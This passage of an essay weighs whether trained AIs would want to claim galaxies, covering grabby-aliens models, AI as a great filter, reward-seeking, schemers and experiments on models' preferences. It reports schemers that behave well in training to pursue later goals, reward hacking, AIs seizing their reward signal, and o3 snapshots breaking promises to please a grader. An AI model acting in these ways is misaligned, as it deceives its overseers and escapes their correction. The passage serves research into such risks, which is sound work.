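The model also implies that quieter aliens may be hard to find. We should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby. If expansion is a likely outcome for civilizations like ours, we have probably always been alone in the Milky Way.

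The evidence that grabby civilizations exist is indirect. The deadline is needed only if humanity is early, and humanity isn't early if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. Kipping notes that a 2025 paper forcefully challenged the hard-steps idea. And if grabby civilizations change their territory in ways too subtle for us to have noticed, we can no longer infer their speed from the empty sky.

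### Reasoning from our own existence

Olson built several models of this kind without the hard-steps assumption. In a 2015 paper, he ran 81 scenarios, combining nine expansion speeds, three assumptions about how late humanity has arrived, and three histories of how often intelligent life appears. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible expander is at least 250 million light-years away. If expanders spread at 90 percent of light speed, astronomers should expect to see fewer than one, however far they look. The largest search he cites covered about 100,000 nearby galaxies and found no waste heat from galaxy-wide engineering, which is unsurprising if expanders are so far away.

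The results depend on how we reason from the fact that we exist. Olson (2015) used the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which we reason as if we were drawn at random from some class of actual observers. The Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to theories on which more observers in our situation exist. It therefore favors a universe with many civilizations, up to the point where expanding civilizations would have left no room for us.

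Under self-indication, Olson found in 2020, the chance that at least one expander is visible from here is

1 − v³/c³,

where v is the speed of expansion. That comes to 87.5 percent at half the speed of light, 27 percent at nine tenths, and 3 percent at 99 percent.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply the same reasoning to the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand. Suppose we initially think this fraction is equally likely to be one in 10 or one in 1,000. Self-indication then makes the lower value 100 times as likely as the higher, because a universe where few civilizations expand has room for 100 times as many like ours. It also makes a maximum expansion speed of a tenth of light speed 729 times as likely as one of nine tenths. Learning to build much faster probes would therefore count against self-indication.

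A low q would not explain why civilizations fail to expand, since they might die out, choose to stay home, or build AIs that stay home. Kipping, too, gets different answers from the two assumptions. Under self-sampling, our existence is almost no evidence of how full the universe is, while under self-indication it is most likely about 63 percent full. Nobody has settled which assumption is right, so these models can't give a firm estimate of how often AIs expand.

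### An AI that outlives its makers

The "great filter" is Hanson's name for whatever stops almost all matter from becoming life that expands and lasts. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI is the filter. Garrett argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so it destroys civilizations within about 100 to 200 years, before they can settle other planets. On optimistic assumptions, a civilization that can send radio signals arises in the Milky Way about once a century. If each lasts only 100 to 200 years, one or two exist at any time, and it isn't surprising that radio searches have found none.

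Garrett describes two ways this could happen. AI-controlled weapons could start a nuclear war that destroyed both the civilization and its AI, leaving neither to send signals. Or a superintelligence could kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus, and then control the planet and be free to expand. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) argues that such an AI is itself an expanding, lasting form of life, so its absence also needs explaining.

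Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and he takes the fact that we see none as more evidence of a filter. But to explain why we see none, he would also have to show that these AIs soon die out, stay home or hide.

Even rare exceptions would spoil the explanation. Suppose every galaxy has produced one civilization like ours, 1 percent of them lost control to a superintelligence, and 1 percent of those AIs expanded at a tenth of light speed. There would then be one expanding AI for every 10,000 galaxies, 100 times as many as it would take to fill half the universe by Kipping's estimate. About 10⁻³⁰ of the universe would remain untouched.

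War is a better explanation in one respect, since it can destroy the AI as well. But it would have to happen in almost every civilization. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the period between acquiring the dangerous technologies and finishing the launches could be as short as a few decades, and that across millions of galaxies, some civilizations should survive that period.

Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a version of the essay on a discussion site, suggest two reasons we might see no sign of AIs. An AI might not want distant resources, for instance if it only wanted to stimulate its own reward, or AIs might expand so fast that nobody sees them coming. A wave crossing the galaxy at 99.9 percent of light speed would arrive only about 100 years after its own light. Another commenter replies that if such waves were common, most civilizations with empty skies would have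 lived much earlier in the history of the universe than we do.

None of this makes AI safe, since superintelligence could still be the greatest danger each civilization faces, even if civilizations are extremely rare. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) draws the more comforting conclusion that machines will never become conscious and will remain tools, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. But an AI doesn't need to be conscious to launch probes, and the sky would look just as empty if there were no other civilizations to build such an AI.

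### What the silence leaves open

The number of visible expanders per galaxy is

civilizations per galaxy × fraction that lead to visible expansion.

An empty sky limits only the product of two numbers: how many civilizations arise per galaxy and what fraction of them expand. If one galaxy in 10 million produces a civilization and every civilization expands, we should see the same sky as if every galaxy produces a civilization but only one in 10 million of them expands.

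Suppose we start with four equally likely possibilities: civilizations are common or rare, and their AIs usually expand visibly or usually don't. The empty sky rules out common civilizations whose AIs usually expand. The other three remain equally likely, so the chance that AIs usually expand falls from a half to a third. Under self-indication, we also weight each possibility by how many observers like us it contains. If a universe with common civilizations contains 1,000 times as many, the chance drops to about 0.1 percent.

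These figures concern visible expansion. As Ivliev argues, the silence counts against loud, galaxy-wide engineering but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly.

We would learn much more from finding another civilization. A radio signal from a nearby star would suggest that civilizations are common, and the lack of visible expansion would then be strong evidence that AIs usually stay home, stay quiet or don't survive. A dormant probe would suggest quiet expansion instead. Ivliev cites a proposal to search existing survey images of the Moon for one.

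## Whether training would produce goals that scale with resources

We see no sign of AIs spreading through space, but that doesn't tell us how often AIs come to want galaxies, so any estimate has to start from how people build AIs. A paperclip maximizer has its goal by definition, but developers don't write goals into today's most capable AIs. They train a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. If the network has motives, they emerge as training adjusts the weights.

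In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the result as a system that can write like many different kinds of people. Instruction tuning then narrows this range to the character of an assistant. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and a grader scores each attempt. In a simple version, each score changes the weights by

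step size × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes the attempt more likely).

Training makes a network's above-average attempts more likely and the rest less likely. The training formula doesn't specify what the network should want, and no training task gives it the chance to acquire a galaxy. People who expect training to produce resource-hungry AIs disagree with people who don't about whether limitless goals are simpler than limited ones, how motives learned on small tasks carry over to much larger opportunities, and what happens when an AI thinks about its own motives.

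### Are limitless goals simpler?

In the MIRI essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky argues that a utility function covering everything in an AI's model of the world is simpler than one with an extra part that limits it in space, time and effort. If he is right, training should tend to find goals without those limits first.

Simplicity matters because ordinary tasks may not distinguish limited goals from limitless ones. On an hour-long programming task, an AI that wants tidy code everywhere and one that wants tidy code only in the file it is editing would do much the same thing and earn the same reward. If each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance of arising, and a limit takes ten bits to describe, the limitless goal starts out 1,024 times as likely, and training on this task would not change that ratio.

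But a limited goal doesn't always require extra machinery. A network that has just read a request already represents it, so a goal of fulfilling that request may take less machinery than a goal about every planet. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that developers can make the motives they intend very salient to an AI, which might give those motives an early advantage. It also notes that discussions of simplicity usually consider a goal in isolation, whereas training has to find weights for the whole system that pursues it.

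*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. In a small grid world, training did proceed in such steps. Training may therefore start with a simple policy but move to a more complex one that earns more reward. Developers could use this to encourage limits on resource use, by including tasks in which an AI loses reward for taking more than it needs. But an AI that learned not to rent extra servers might not apply the same restraint to resources in space.

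### A hundred wants

Yudkowsky imagines that training would produce a messy utility function with a hundred parts rather than one neat goal like making paperclips. He thinks that on at least one of those parts, the AI probably "can always do a little better by expending one more erg of energy" (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). He considers this enough to make the AI want to enclose the whole Sun.

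If the wants were independent, a 0.7 percent chance of each being insatiable would be enough to make it more likely than not that at least one was. At 5 percent each, the chance of at least one would be 99.4 percent. Even a very weak insatiable want would dominate a simple sum of wants at a large enough scale.

The wants wouldn't be independent, though, because the same training produces all of them. If that training ties every want to the task at hand, a hundred wants are no more dangerous than one. Yudkowsky's reasoning also applies to wants that rule out expansion, since one of the hundred might be to never act without permission. To stop expansion, that want would have to take priority over the others and apply to empty galaxies as well as to people's property. An insatiable want could lead to expansion more easily, because one use for the extra energy would be enough.

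### Training for persistence

Another argument is based on the difficulty of the tasks. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer and aging, and Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing mind could do either. Training on harder problems rewards an AI for noticing errors, backing up and trying another approach, so he expects it to make AIs more tenacious by default. He compares such AIs to Stockfish, a chess program that plays for every pawn but has no passion for chess. A version that gave up a pawn or two when it was sure to win would not be simpler to build.

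*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving them, and that in capable models such reasoning tends to lead to plans to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

Stockfish plays chess tenaciously but pursues nothing outside the game, which shows that tenacity needn't extend beyond the task. An AI trained to work very hard on a disease might try to acquire every data center on Earth while it searched for a cure, then have no use for them once it found one. The argument that a hardworking AI would claim galaxies also requires that its goal have no natural end.

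Yudkowsky's reply appeals partly to commercial incentives. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even if OpenAI stopped, its competitors would continue. So an AI with modest goals wouldn't stop companies from building more AIs, although one with larger goals might if it succeeded.

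Developers also have commercial reasons to reject AIs that seek resources for themselves. A customer who uses a coding agent wants good code and doesn't need the agent to care about anything else. An agent that moves money or takes over servers for its own projects is a liability long before it is superintelligent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that companies test their models before release and change the training if they dislike the results. A motive therefore has to pass the developers' tests as well as earn reward.

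Commercial pressure is likely to work best on agents people can supervise. Outcomes are often easier to score than the methods an AI used to achieve them. For example, a trading firm sees its profits every day, but a court might take years to decide whether a trade was legal. As AIs become more capable, people may also give them broader authority, and a sufficiently capable AI could behave well in tests because it understood their purpose.

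### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who proved many of the theorems on power-seeking, thinks people often misunderstand reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he considers an AI rewarded for picking up trash. He expects the reward to strengthen the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash, going toward it and putting it away, and writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Others might instead expect the AI to want reward, or to value tidy rooms exactly as the reward function scores them.

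In the formula for changing the weights, reward determines how far the weights move and in which direction, but the network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or have any concept of it. For example, a network trained to collect trash can become very good at it without representing its score.

Turner and others developed this idea into shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of learned influences, or shards, that activate in situations like those that formed them. A robot with a trash shard might pick up a can on the floor but not try to collect the debris orbiting the Earth. Such an agent has no single curve U(R) for how much it values resources, because its values depend on its situation.

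One can also argue for contextual values by counting. With 1,000 possible goals and ten situations, there are 10³⁰ ways to assign a goal to each situation, and only 1,000 of them use the same goal throughout. The weakness of this argument, as of any such count, is that training doesn't choose at random. A network that learned an unrelated goal for each situation would also cope badly with new situations.

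Turner's argument also has critics. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Whether it is depends partly on the algorithm. One that learns to predict reward and then searches for plans with high predicted reward aims at reward directly. Even when an AI doesn't need to think about reward, a capable one might work out that it is in training and start thinking about it.

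*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, which people often confuse. A reward-seeking AI reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly, while a reward-hacking AI earns high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. A boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of a grader. An AI that decides not to cheat on a coding test only because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

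### Motives that carry over

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes room for both Turner's view and Yudkowsky's. In the model, reinforcement learning strengthens any pattern of thought that leads to rewarded behavior, whether it is a narrow habit or a plan for the far future. If reward alone decides which patterns gain influence, three kinds of AI can do equally well:

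- an AI that seeks reward, or something closely tied to it;
- a schemer, which behaves well in training because it needs developers to deploy it before it can pursue some later goal, such as making paperclips;
- an AI with a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the same behavior.

These AIs can behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on other factors. Simplicity may favor a general motive, because one motive can cover every situation. Counting the possible goals favors schemers, because an AI could scheme for so many long-term ones. Speed favors the patchwork, because an AI with a habit of closing brackets doesn't have to work out how that would eventually lead to more paperclips.

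The network's starting point may also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a motive that already drives many of a network's attempts when reinforcement learning begins has more chances to earn reward and grow. If pretraining and instruction tuning leave mostly helpful motives, these could keep their lead as long as they also earn high scores.

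A patchwork of narrow habits and motives is weakest on unfamiliar tasks. When an AI has no suitable habit for a task but can tell what would earn reward, the training update strengthens the general motive that supplied the answer. But developers might use only a handful of grading methods, in which case one narrow motive for each might be enough.

*Physics of RL* turns this into a toy mathematical model. The AI attempts each task either with or without reasoning about reward, and it gets better at each approach by using it. Practice in one environment (a type of task, with its own grading) partly carries over to similar ones. Under the model's assumptions, an AI that rarely reasons about reward at the start can end up doing so most of the time if its training is varied enough. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

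Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI companies and research groups, develops a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it against several models and training setups. They argue that such measurements offer a common way to test what have so far been mostly qualitative claims about how traits spread.

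A calculation with invented numbers shows why varied training could favor a general strategy such as seeking reward. Suppose developers run 10,000 rounds of training. If they run them all in one environment, a habit specific to that environment and a general strategy both get 10,000 rounds of practice. If they spread the rounds evenly over 1,000 environments, each local habit gets only ten. But if a tenth of a general strategy's practice in one environment carries over to each of the others, the strategy gets the equivalent of about 1,000 rounds in every environment.

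Companies want AIs that can do many kinds of work, so trained values may not stay tied to narrow situations. But strategies that work across environments can be harmless, such as checking one's work. A commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that arithmetic also generalizes well. Another commenter suggests that seeking reward may not be worth learning if it depends on the same local skills as doing the task directly.

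The essay says much of its analysis would apply equally to power-seeking that helps an AI with its tasks, so gathering resources might spread in the same way if many tasks rewarded it. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes the possibility that an AI develops goals such as knowledge, power or resources because they were so often useful during training. Training would lead most directly to an AI claiming the stars if it made the AI want resources for their own sake.

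### What a reward-seeker would do with a star

Even if training does produce reward-seekers, how many resources they seek depends on exactly what they want. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives wanting a high score from a grader as its leading example of a goal that is easy to satisfy. Developers could supply the score without changing the weights of the AI that people use. It would be harder to satisfy an AI that wanted influence over those weights, or anything that depends on distant places or the far future.

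An AI that cares only about its score on the current task has no use for distant stars. If the task lasts an hour, a radio signal can't get to Jupiter and back before it ends. Even at the speed of light, a round trip to the nearest star takes about eight and a half years. Such an AI could still be dangerous, since it might seize the computer that records its score, but it would have no reason to launch a probe. An AI that can decide when the task ends is an exception, because it might keep the task going for as long as it could.

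An AI that wants a perfect score forever is closer to the one guarding the camera in Cohen and colleagues' argument. It doesn't need a galaxy for power. Fusion releases about 0.7 percent of the fuel's mass as energy, so if keeping the reward at its maximum takes one watt, a star's worth of hydrogen would last around 4 × 10³⁷ years, about 4,000 times the 10³⁴ years that matter itself might last. Other stars would be useful mainly for protection, and the gain from protection can shrink very quickly.

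The differences between neighboring goals are large:

| What the AI wants | What a distant star adds |
| --- | --- |
| A high score on the current short task | Nothing |
| A perfect score forever | A little extra security, which may not be worth the risk |
| The largest reward its memory can store | More memory, with each extra bit doubling the largest possible reward |
| The approval of its present developers | Almost nothing |
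| As much approval as possible, from anyone | Room for more approving minds, without limit |
| Resources for their own sake | As much as the previous star did |

During training, an AI with any of these goals might do its assigned work and try to please the grader. We would have to know how its motive extended to new situations to tell whether it wanted approval from its developers or from as many minds as possible.

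Training could go wrong even if the AI doesn't seek reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines an AI rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The AI might take over its own reward signal and build a fortress around its processors. Or it might never think about reward, but force the user to exercise forever and stop anyone from interfering. Both outcomes would be terrible, but neither obviously requires another star, except for security.

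Redwood Research doubts that satisfying wants that take few resources would be enough for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, partly because these AIs might also have more ambitious motives. If they do, those motives would still drive their behavior after the smaller wants were met.

### When an AI examines its own motives

The argument so far has treated an AI's motives as fixed by training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the model's most important omission is the effect of reflection and deliberation. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that reflection will be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs.

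An AI with a patchwork of motives could make them more consistent by reflecting on them. Suppose it likes orderly files in one setting and happy users in another, and then gains control of a star system, where none of its habits apply. It has to decide what its motives imply there. If it simply adds them up, the one that is hardest to satisfy will dominate at that scale. If it treats some motives as promises or as rules about its own conduct, it might reach a consistent view that leaves the stars alone.

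Yudkowsky warns against taking an AI's present lack of ambition as evidence of what it would do given the opportunity. Someone you know may seem to have no wish to rule the universe, but nobody has offered them the chance. Similarly, an AI that has never had a chance to acquire a star hasn't shown whether it would take one.

A limit is more likely to survive if the AI sees it as part of what it wants. People look for ways around a tiresome expenses form, but few look for ways to stop caring about their friends. An AI that sees a limit on its resources as an obstacle might remove it when designing a successor, while an AI that values restraint has a reason to make its successor restrained too. Either kind of AI could obey the limit perfectly throughout training.

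Some AIs might never settle their motives, and values that shift with context could then prevent very long projects. An AI that wanted galaxies only on some days might abandon a launcher that took decades to build. But expansion is much easier to start than to undo. If a full swarm of solar collectors already existed for some other purpose, Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion launches would take six hours, and the AI could not recall the probes if its motives later changed.

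Training may not stay at human scale either. The same comment on the behavioral selection model discusses the case where AIs keep learning after deployment. An AI that ran a mine on the Moon could earn reward for opening one on an asteroid, and later for industries farther out. Each step would be only slightly larger than the last, so the AI's motives would not have to extend from office work to galaxies all at once.

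## What experiments on current models show

Experiments on today's language models can test the argument for expansion only indirectly. Researchers can ask the models to choose between outcomes, give them small tasks that have a natural limit, and change their beliefs about what earns reward. The results bear on three of the argument's four premises: that the AI acts on a goal, that more resources would serve that goal, and that nothing else outweighs the gain.

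### Whether models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which ranged from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, and recorded how often the model picked each option.

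They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)],

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. With no gap it gives 50 percent, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84 percent.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 percent of preferences between pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50 percent for a program that answered at random. The fit improved as models became more capable, and circular preferences fell below 1 percent of the sampled triples in the largest models. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their prizes, as an expected utility maximizer would.

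These results support the first premise, but only for answers to short questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 percent of the time. An AI that claimed galaxies would have to act on the same preferences over a long series of decisions.

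The more capable models also had a slightly stronger preference for outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and a weaker preference for coercive power. A dislike of coercion is relevant to the fourth premise, but it wouldn't stop an AI from claiming an empty galaxy, where there would be no one to coerce.

### The value of one more

Coherent preferences can have any shape. To find the shape, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of various goods, including human lives in different countries, and found that a logarithmic curve often fit very well:

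U(N) = a ln N + b.

An AI that valued stars this way would have a logarithmic goal, which flattens but has no ceiling.

One problem with this reading of the curve is that the method infers the size of a utility gap largely from how consistently the model picks one option over the other, and consistency can depend on how the question is presented. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse and ranked the investments consistently. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third investment that was worse in every respect, could affect how strongly a model favored an option.

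Buchanan and Foster found that measurements of preference strength were unstable. This matters a great deal for judging an AI's appetite for resources, because AIs with limitless goals and AIs with bounded goals differ only in how strongly they prefer more stars.

Asking models about feelings gives an even flatter curve. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models rate how good or bad they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, then fitted a power of the amount to the ratings of nine models. The exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Even at 0.37, the rated feeling is only about four and a half times as strong for a sum 60 times as large. These ratings may reflect how people write about money more than how the models would use it.

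Mazeika and colleagues also measured patience by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward t years away keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value. If k were one in ten million, a galaxy that takes 5 billion years to reach would keep about 1/500 of its value, compared with 1 part in 10²¹⁷ under a constant discount rate of k per year. A hyperbolic discounter could have a reason to send probes across the reachable universe when an agent with a constant discount rate would not. But this extrapolates from delays of at most five years to one a billion times longer.

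### Gambling with money, computing and autonomy

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of nine models, most of them from 2026. In the money test, a model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely prizes, one 50 percent above the gamble's average and the other 50 percent below it. The researchers varied the sure amount to find where the model switched between the two options, and raised the average prize from $10 to $10 million.

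A model that valued every dollar equally would switch from the gamble to a sure payment when the payment equaled the gamble's average payout. If each extra dollar is worth less to the model than the last, it should accept less than the average to avoid the gamble. The table compares this discount for six models with the discounts implied by five utility curves, assuming that the AI judges each gamble separately and ignores any money it already has.

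| Model or curve | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | at most 4% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Linear curve | 0% | 0% |
| Square root curve | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logarithmic curve, ln R | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Bounded curve, halfway to its ceiling at $1,000 | 0.2% | 25% |
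| Curve from *Risk-Averse AIs*, with α = 0.01 | 1.2% | 50% |

The four more advanced models became more cautious as the sums grew, which none of the unbounded curves in the table would predict. At $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5 was about as cautious as an agent close to the ceiling of the bounded curve. None of the models was nearly as cautious as *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to be.

This is some evidence against a resource-linear goal, but Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they didn't separate dislike of risk from diminishing value. They suggest that the models may be imitating people, who also become more cautious as stakes rise, or that safety training may have made the models careful with large sums. The experiment also involved no real money. $10 million is roughly a ten-millionth of what the world economy produces in a year, so a curve that flattens there might reflect what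 money can buy for a person and be little evidence of how a model would value a star.

With abstract tokens instead of dollars, the trend across generations reverses. Offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 switched between 9 and 10, recorded as 9.5, which counts as exactly risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly just calculate the average payoff. As evidence, they found that older models were more risk-neutral when they could see all the options together or reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

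If that explanation is right, linear choices about tokens are weak evidence of a linear goal. A student can solve a probability problem about marbles without wanting an unlimited number of them. The result would matter more if a model applied the same calculation to resources it controlled, because an agent that tried to maximize every number would behave like a resource-linear agent whether or not it valued the resources.

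One variation comes closer to resources that an AI might use. In it, the tokens determined how many extra processor cores an AI would receive, or how strongly its responses would be steered toward helpfulness. Eight of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, changed their choices in response to at least one added consequence, including money for a human user. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 were toward the sure amount.

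In the other, models chose how many of their decisions they could make without human review. Claude Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 out of 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 for the same gamble because its average was 45. Mikaelson and colleagues count Opus's choice as risk aversion, but Opus may have had no preference for more autonomy. If so, its choice is evidence about whether something else outweighs the gain from more autonomy, but is little evidence of whether that gain diminishes as autonomy increases.

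### Tasks with a natural limit

A model might also overshoot a limit it has been given. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple text games of 100 steps, played ten times each. In one game, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random events pushed it up or down. Another game had two such quantities. In a third, the model divided a limited harvest between two goods, and each unit of a good was worth less the more of it the model already had. The model saw its rewards after every step, and they fell when it overshot a target.

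Both models mostly managed a single target. With two, they often did well for a while and then kept increasing one quantity. In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, then 25. By the end it was adding more than 300 at a time and was almost 11,000 units above the target. In a trial with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku first balanced the two goods, then put everything into one of them, finishing with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the goods helped a lot, though some trials still failed.

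Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that language models may fall back on maximizing one thing when they are confused, which would worry anyone who hopes to keep an AI modest by giving it a satiable goal. But *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, includes among its other explanations that the models were copying the pattern of their own recent answers. This explanation fits the details well. A program trained to continue text could easily continue the sequence 15, 20, 25, and in another game GPT-4o mini got stuck harvesting 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 for no benefit.

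A model that keeps adding units while its reward falls is not choosing its actions to serve the goal it was given, and it may not be pursuing any other goal. A model stuck in such a loop could do damage if it controlled a factory, but it would be unlikely to design a working probe. Hiding the model's past answers while still showing it the current quantities would help determine whether it is copying those answers or has a tendency to maximize.

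### Working for the grader

A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want can behave identically in training. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader.

In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish. If the model cared only about what its developers wanted, it should have followed the leaders' preference in both cases.

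The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 percent and 9 percent, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 points to 86.

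This is the best evidence here that training can give a model a target that overrides its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues changed only the model's beliefs, and its behavior changed with them, which is more convincing than asking the model what it wants. However, the trend varied between tasks, and safety training might have changed the results.

The experiment doesn't establish how much the model wants. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some later goal.

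### Wrong goals and random errors

Even a model with an insatiable goal has to pursue it consistently to get anywhere. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes look like steady pursuit of the wrong goal or like random failures. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but all from variance, because its average answer is right. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

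Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

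This counts against the first premise for long projects such as settling a galaxy. But incoherence is measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise even as a model improves. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, total error halves and the model gets better at pursuing any goal it has, yet incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent. Varied actions can also serve one goal. An AI that sought more computing power by renting servers on one run and by persuading its owner on another would look inconsistent if researchers scored only its actions.

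Random errors are also easier to remove than bias. Averaging the answers of 100 independent runs would reduce the variance in the example from 9 to 0.09 without changing the bias. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made models more coherent. A superintelligence that could run many copies of itself and check their work might be much more consistent than any single copy, although physical actions can't always be repeated and averaged.

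### What models say they value

Early tests in 2026 examined models' answers about the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. The answers differed between model families, but they tended to keep human interests at the center even when the testers supplied written principles that pointed elsewhere. Taken at face value, this would be mildly reassuring, since an AI that put humans first might leave them plenty of resources. We still wouldn't know whether it would settle empty galaxies on their behalf.

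Stated views are weak evidence of goals, because a model can describe good values without acting on them. GPT-4o may deny valuing people in one country above those in another, but Mazeika and colleagues found large differences in how it valued them when they combined its choices. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's explanation of a choice may not be the real reason for it. Højmark and colleagues selected a transcript that gives a more direct example, in which one of the o3 snapshots decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that answer.

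### How the evidence divides

The results are slight evidence against a goal that values resources linearly, mainly because the more advanced models became more cautious as the sums of money grew. They are much weaker evidence against expansion, since an agent with logarithmic or bounded utility would still take a star if it could do so without risk or sacrifice.

| Result | Premise it bears on | Distance from the question of galaxies |
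| --- | --- | --- |
| **Favors unlimited appetite** | | |
| Newer models maximize average tokens | More resources serve the goal | From 20 imaginary tokens to stars |
| Small models overshoot their targets | More resources serve the goal | From text games that may show only copying |
| GPT-4o discounts hyperbolically | More resources serve the goal, even after a long wait | From five years to billions |
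| **Counts against it** | | |
| Logarithmic value of quantities | More resources serve the goal | From short answers whose strength depends on presentation |
| Growing caution with larger sums | More resources serve the goal | From $10 million to more than the world economy |
| Claude Opus 5 declines autonomy | Nothing else outweighs the gain | From one imagined choice to real control |
| Errors become less consistent on longer tasks | The AI acts on a goal | From single tasks to projects lasting millennia |
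| **Neutral** | | |
| Preferences fit a utility function | The AI acts on a goal | The function could have any shape |
| o3 increasingly follows the grader | The AI acts on a goal | A grader's approval may need no stars |
| Human-centered views of cosmic norms | Nothing else outweighs the gain | From words to actions |

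## What an expanding AI would leave or trade to others

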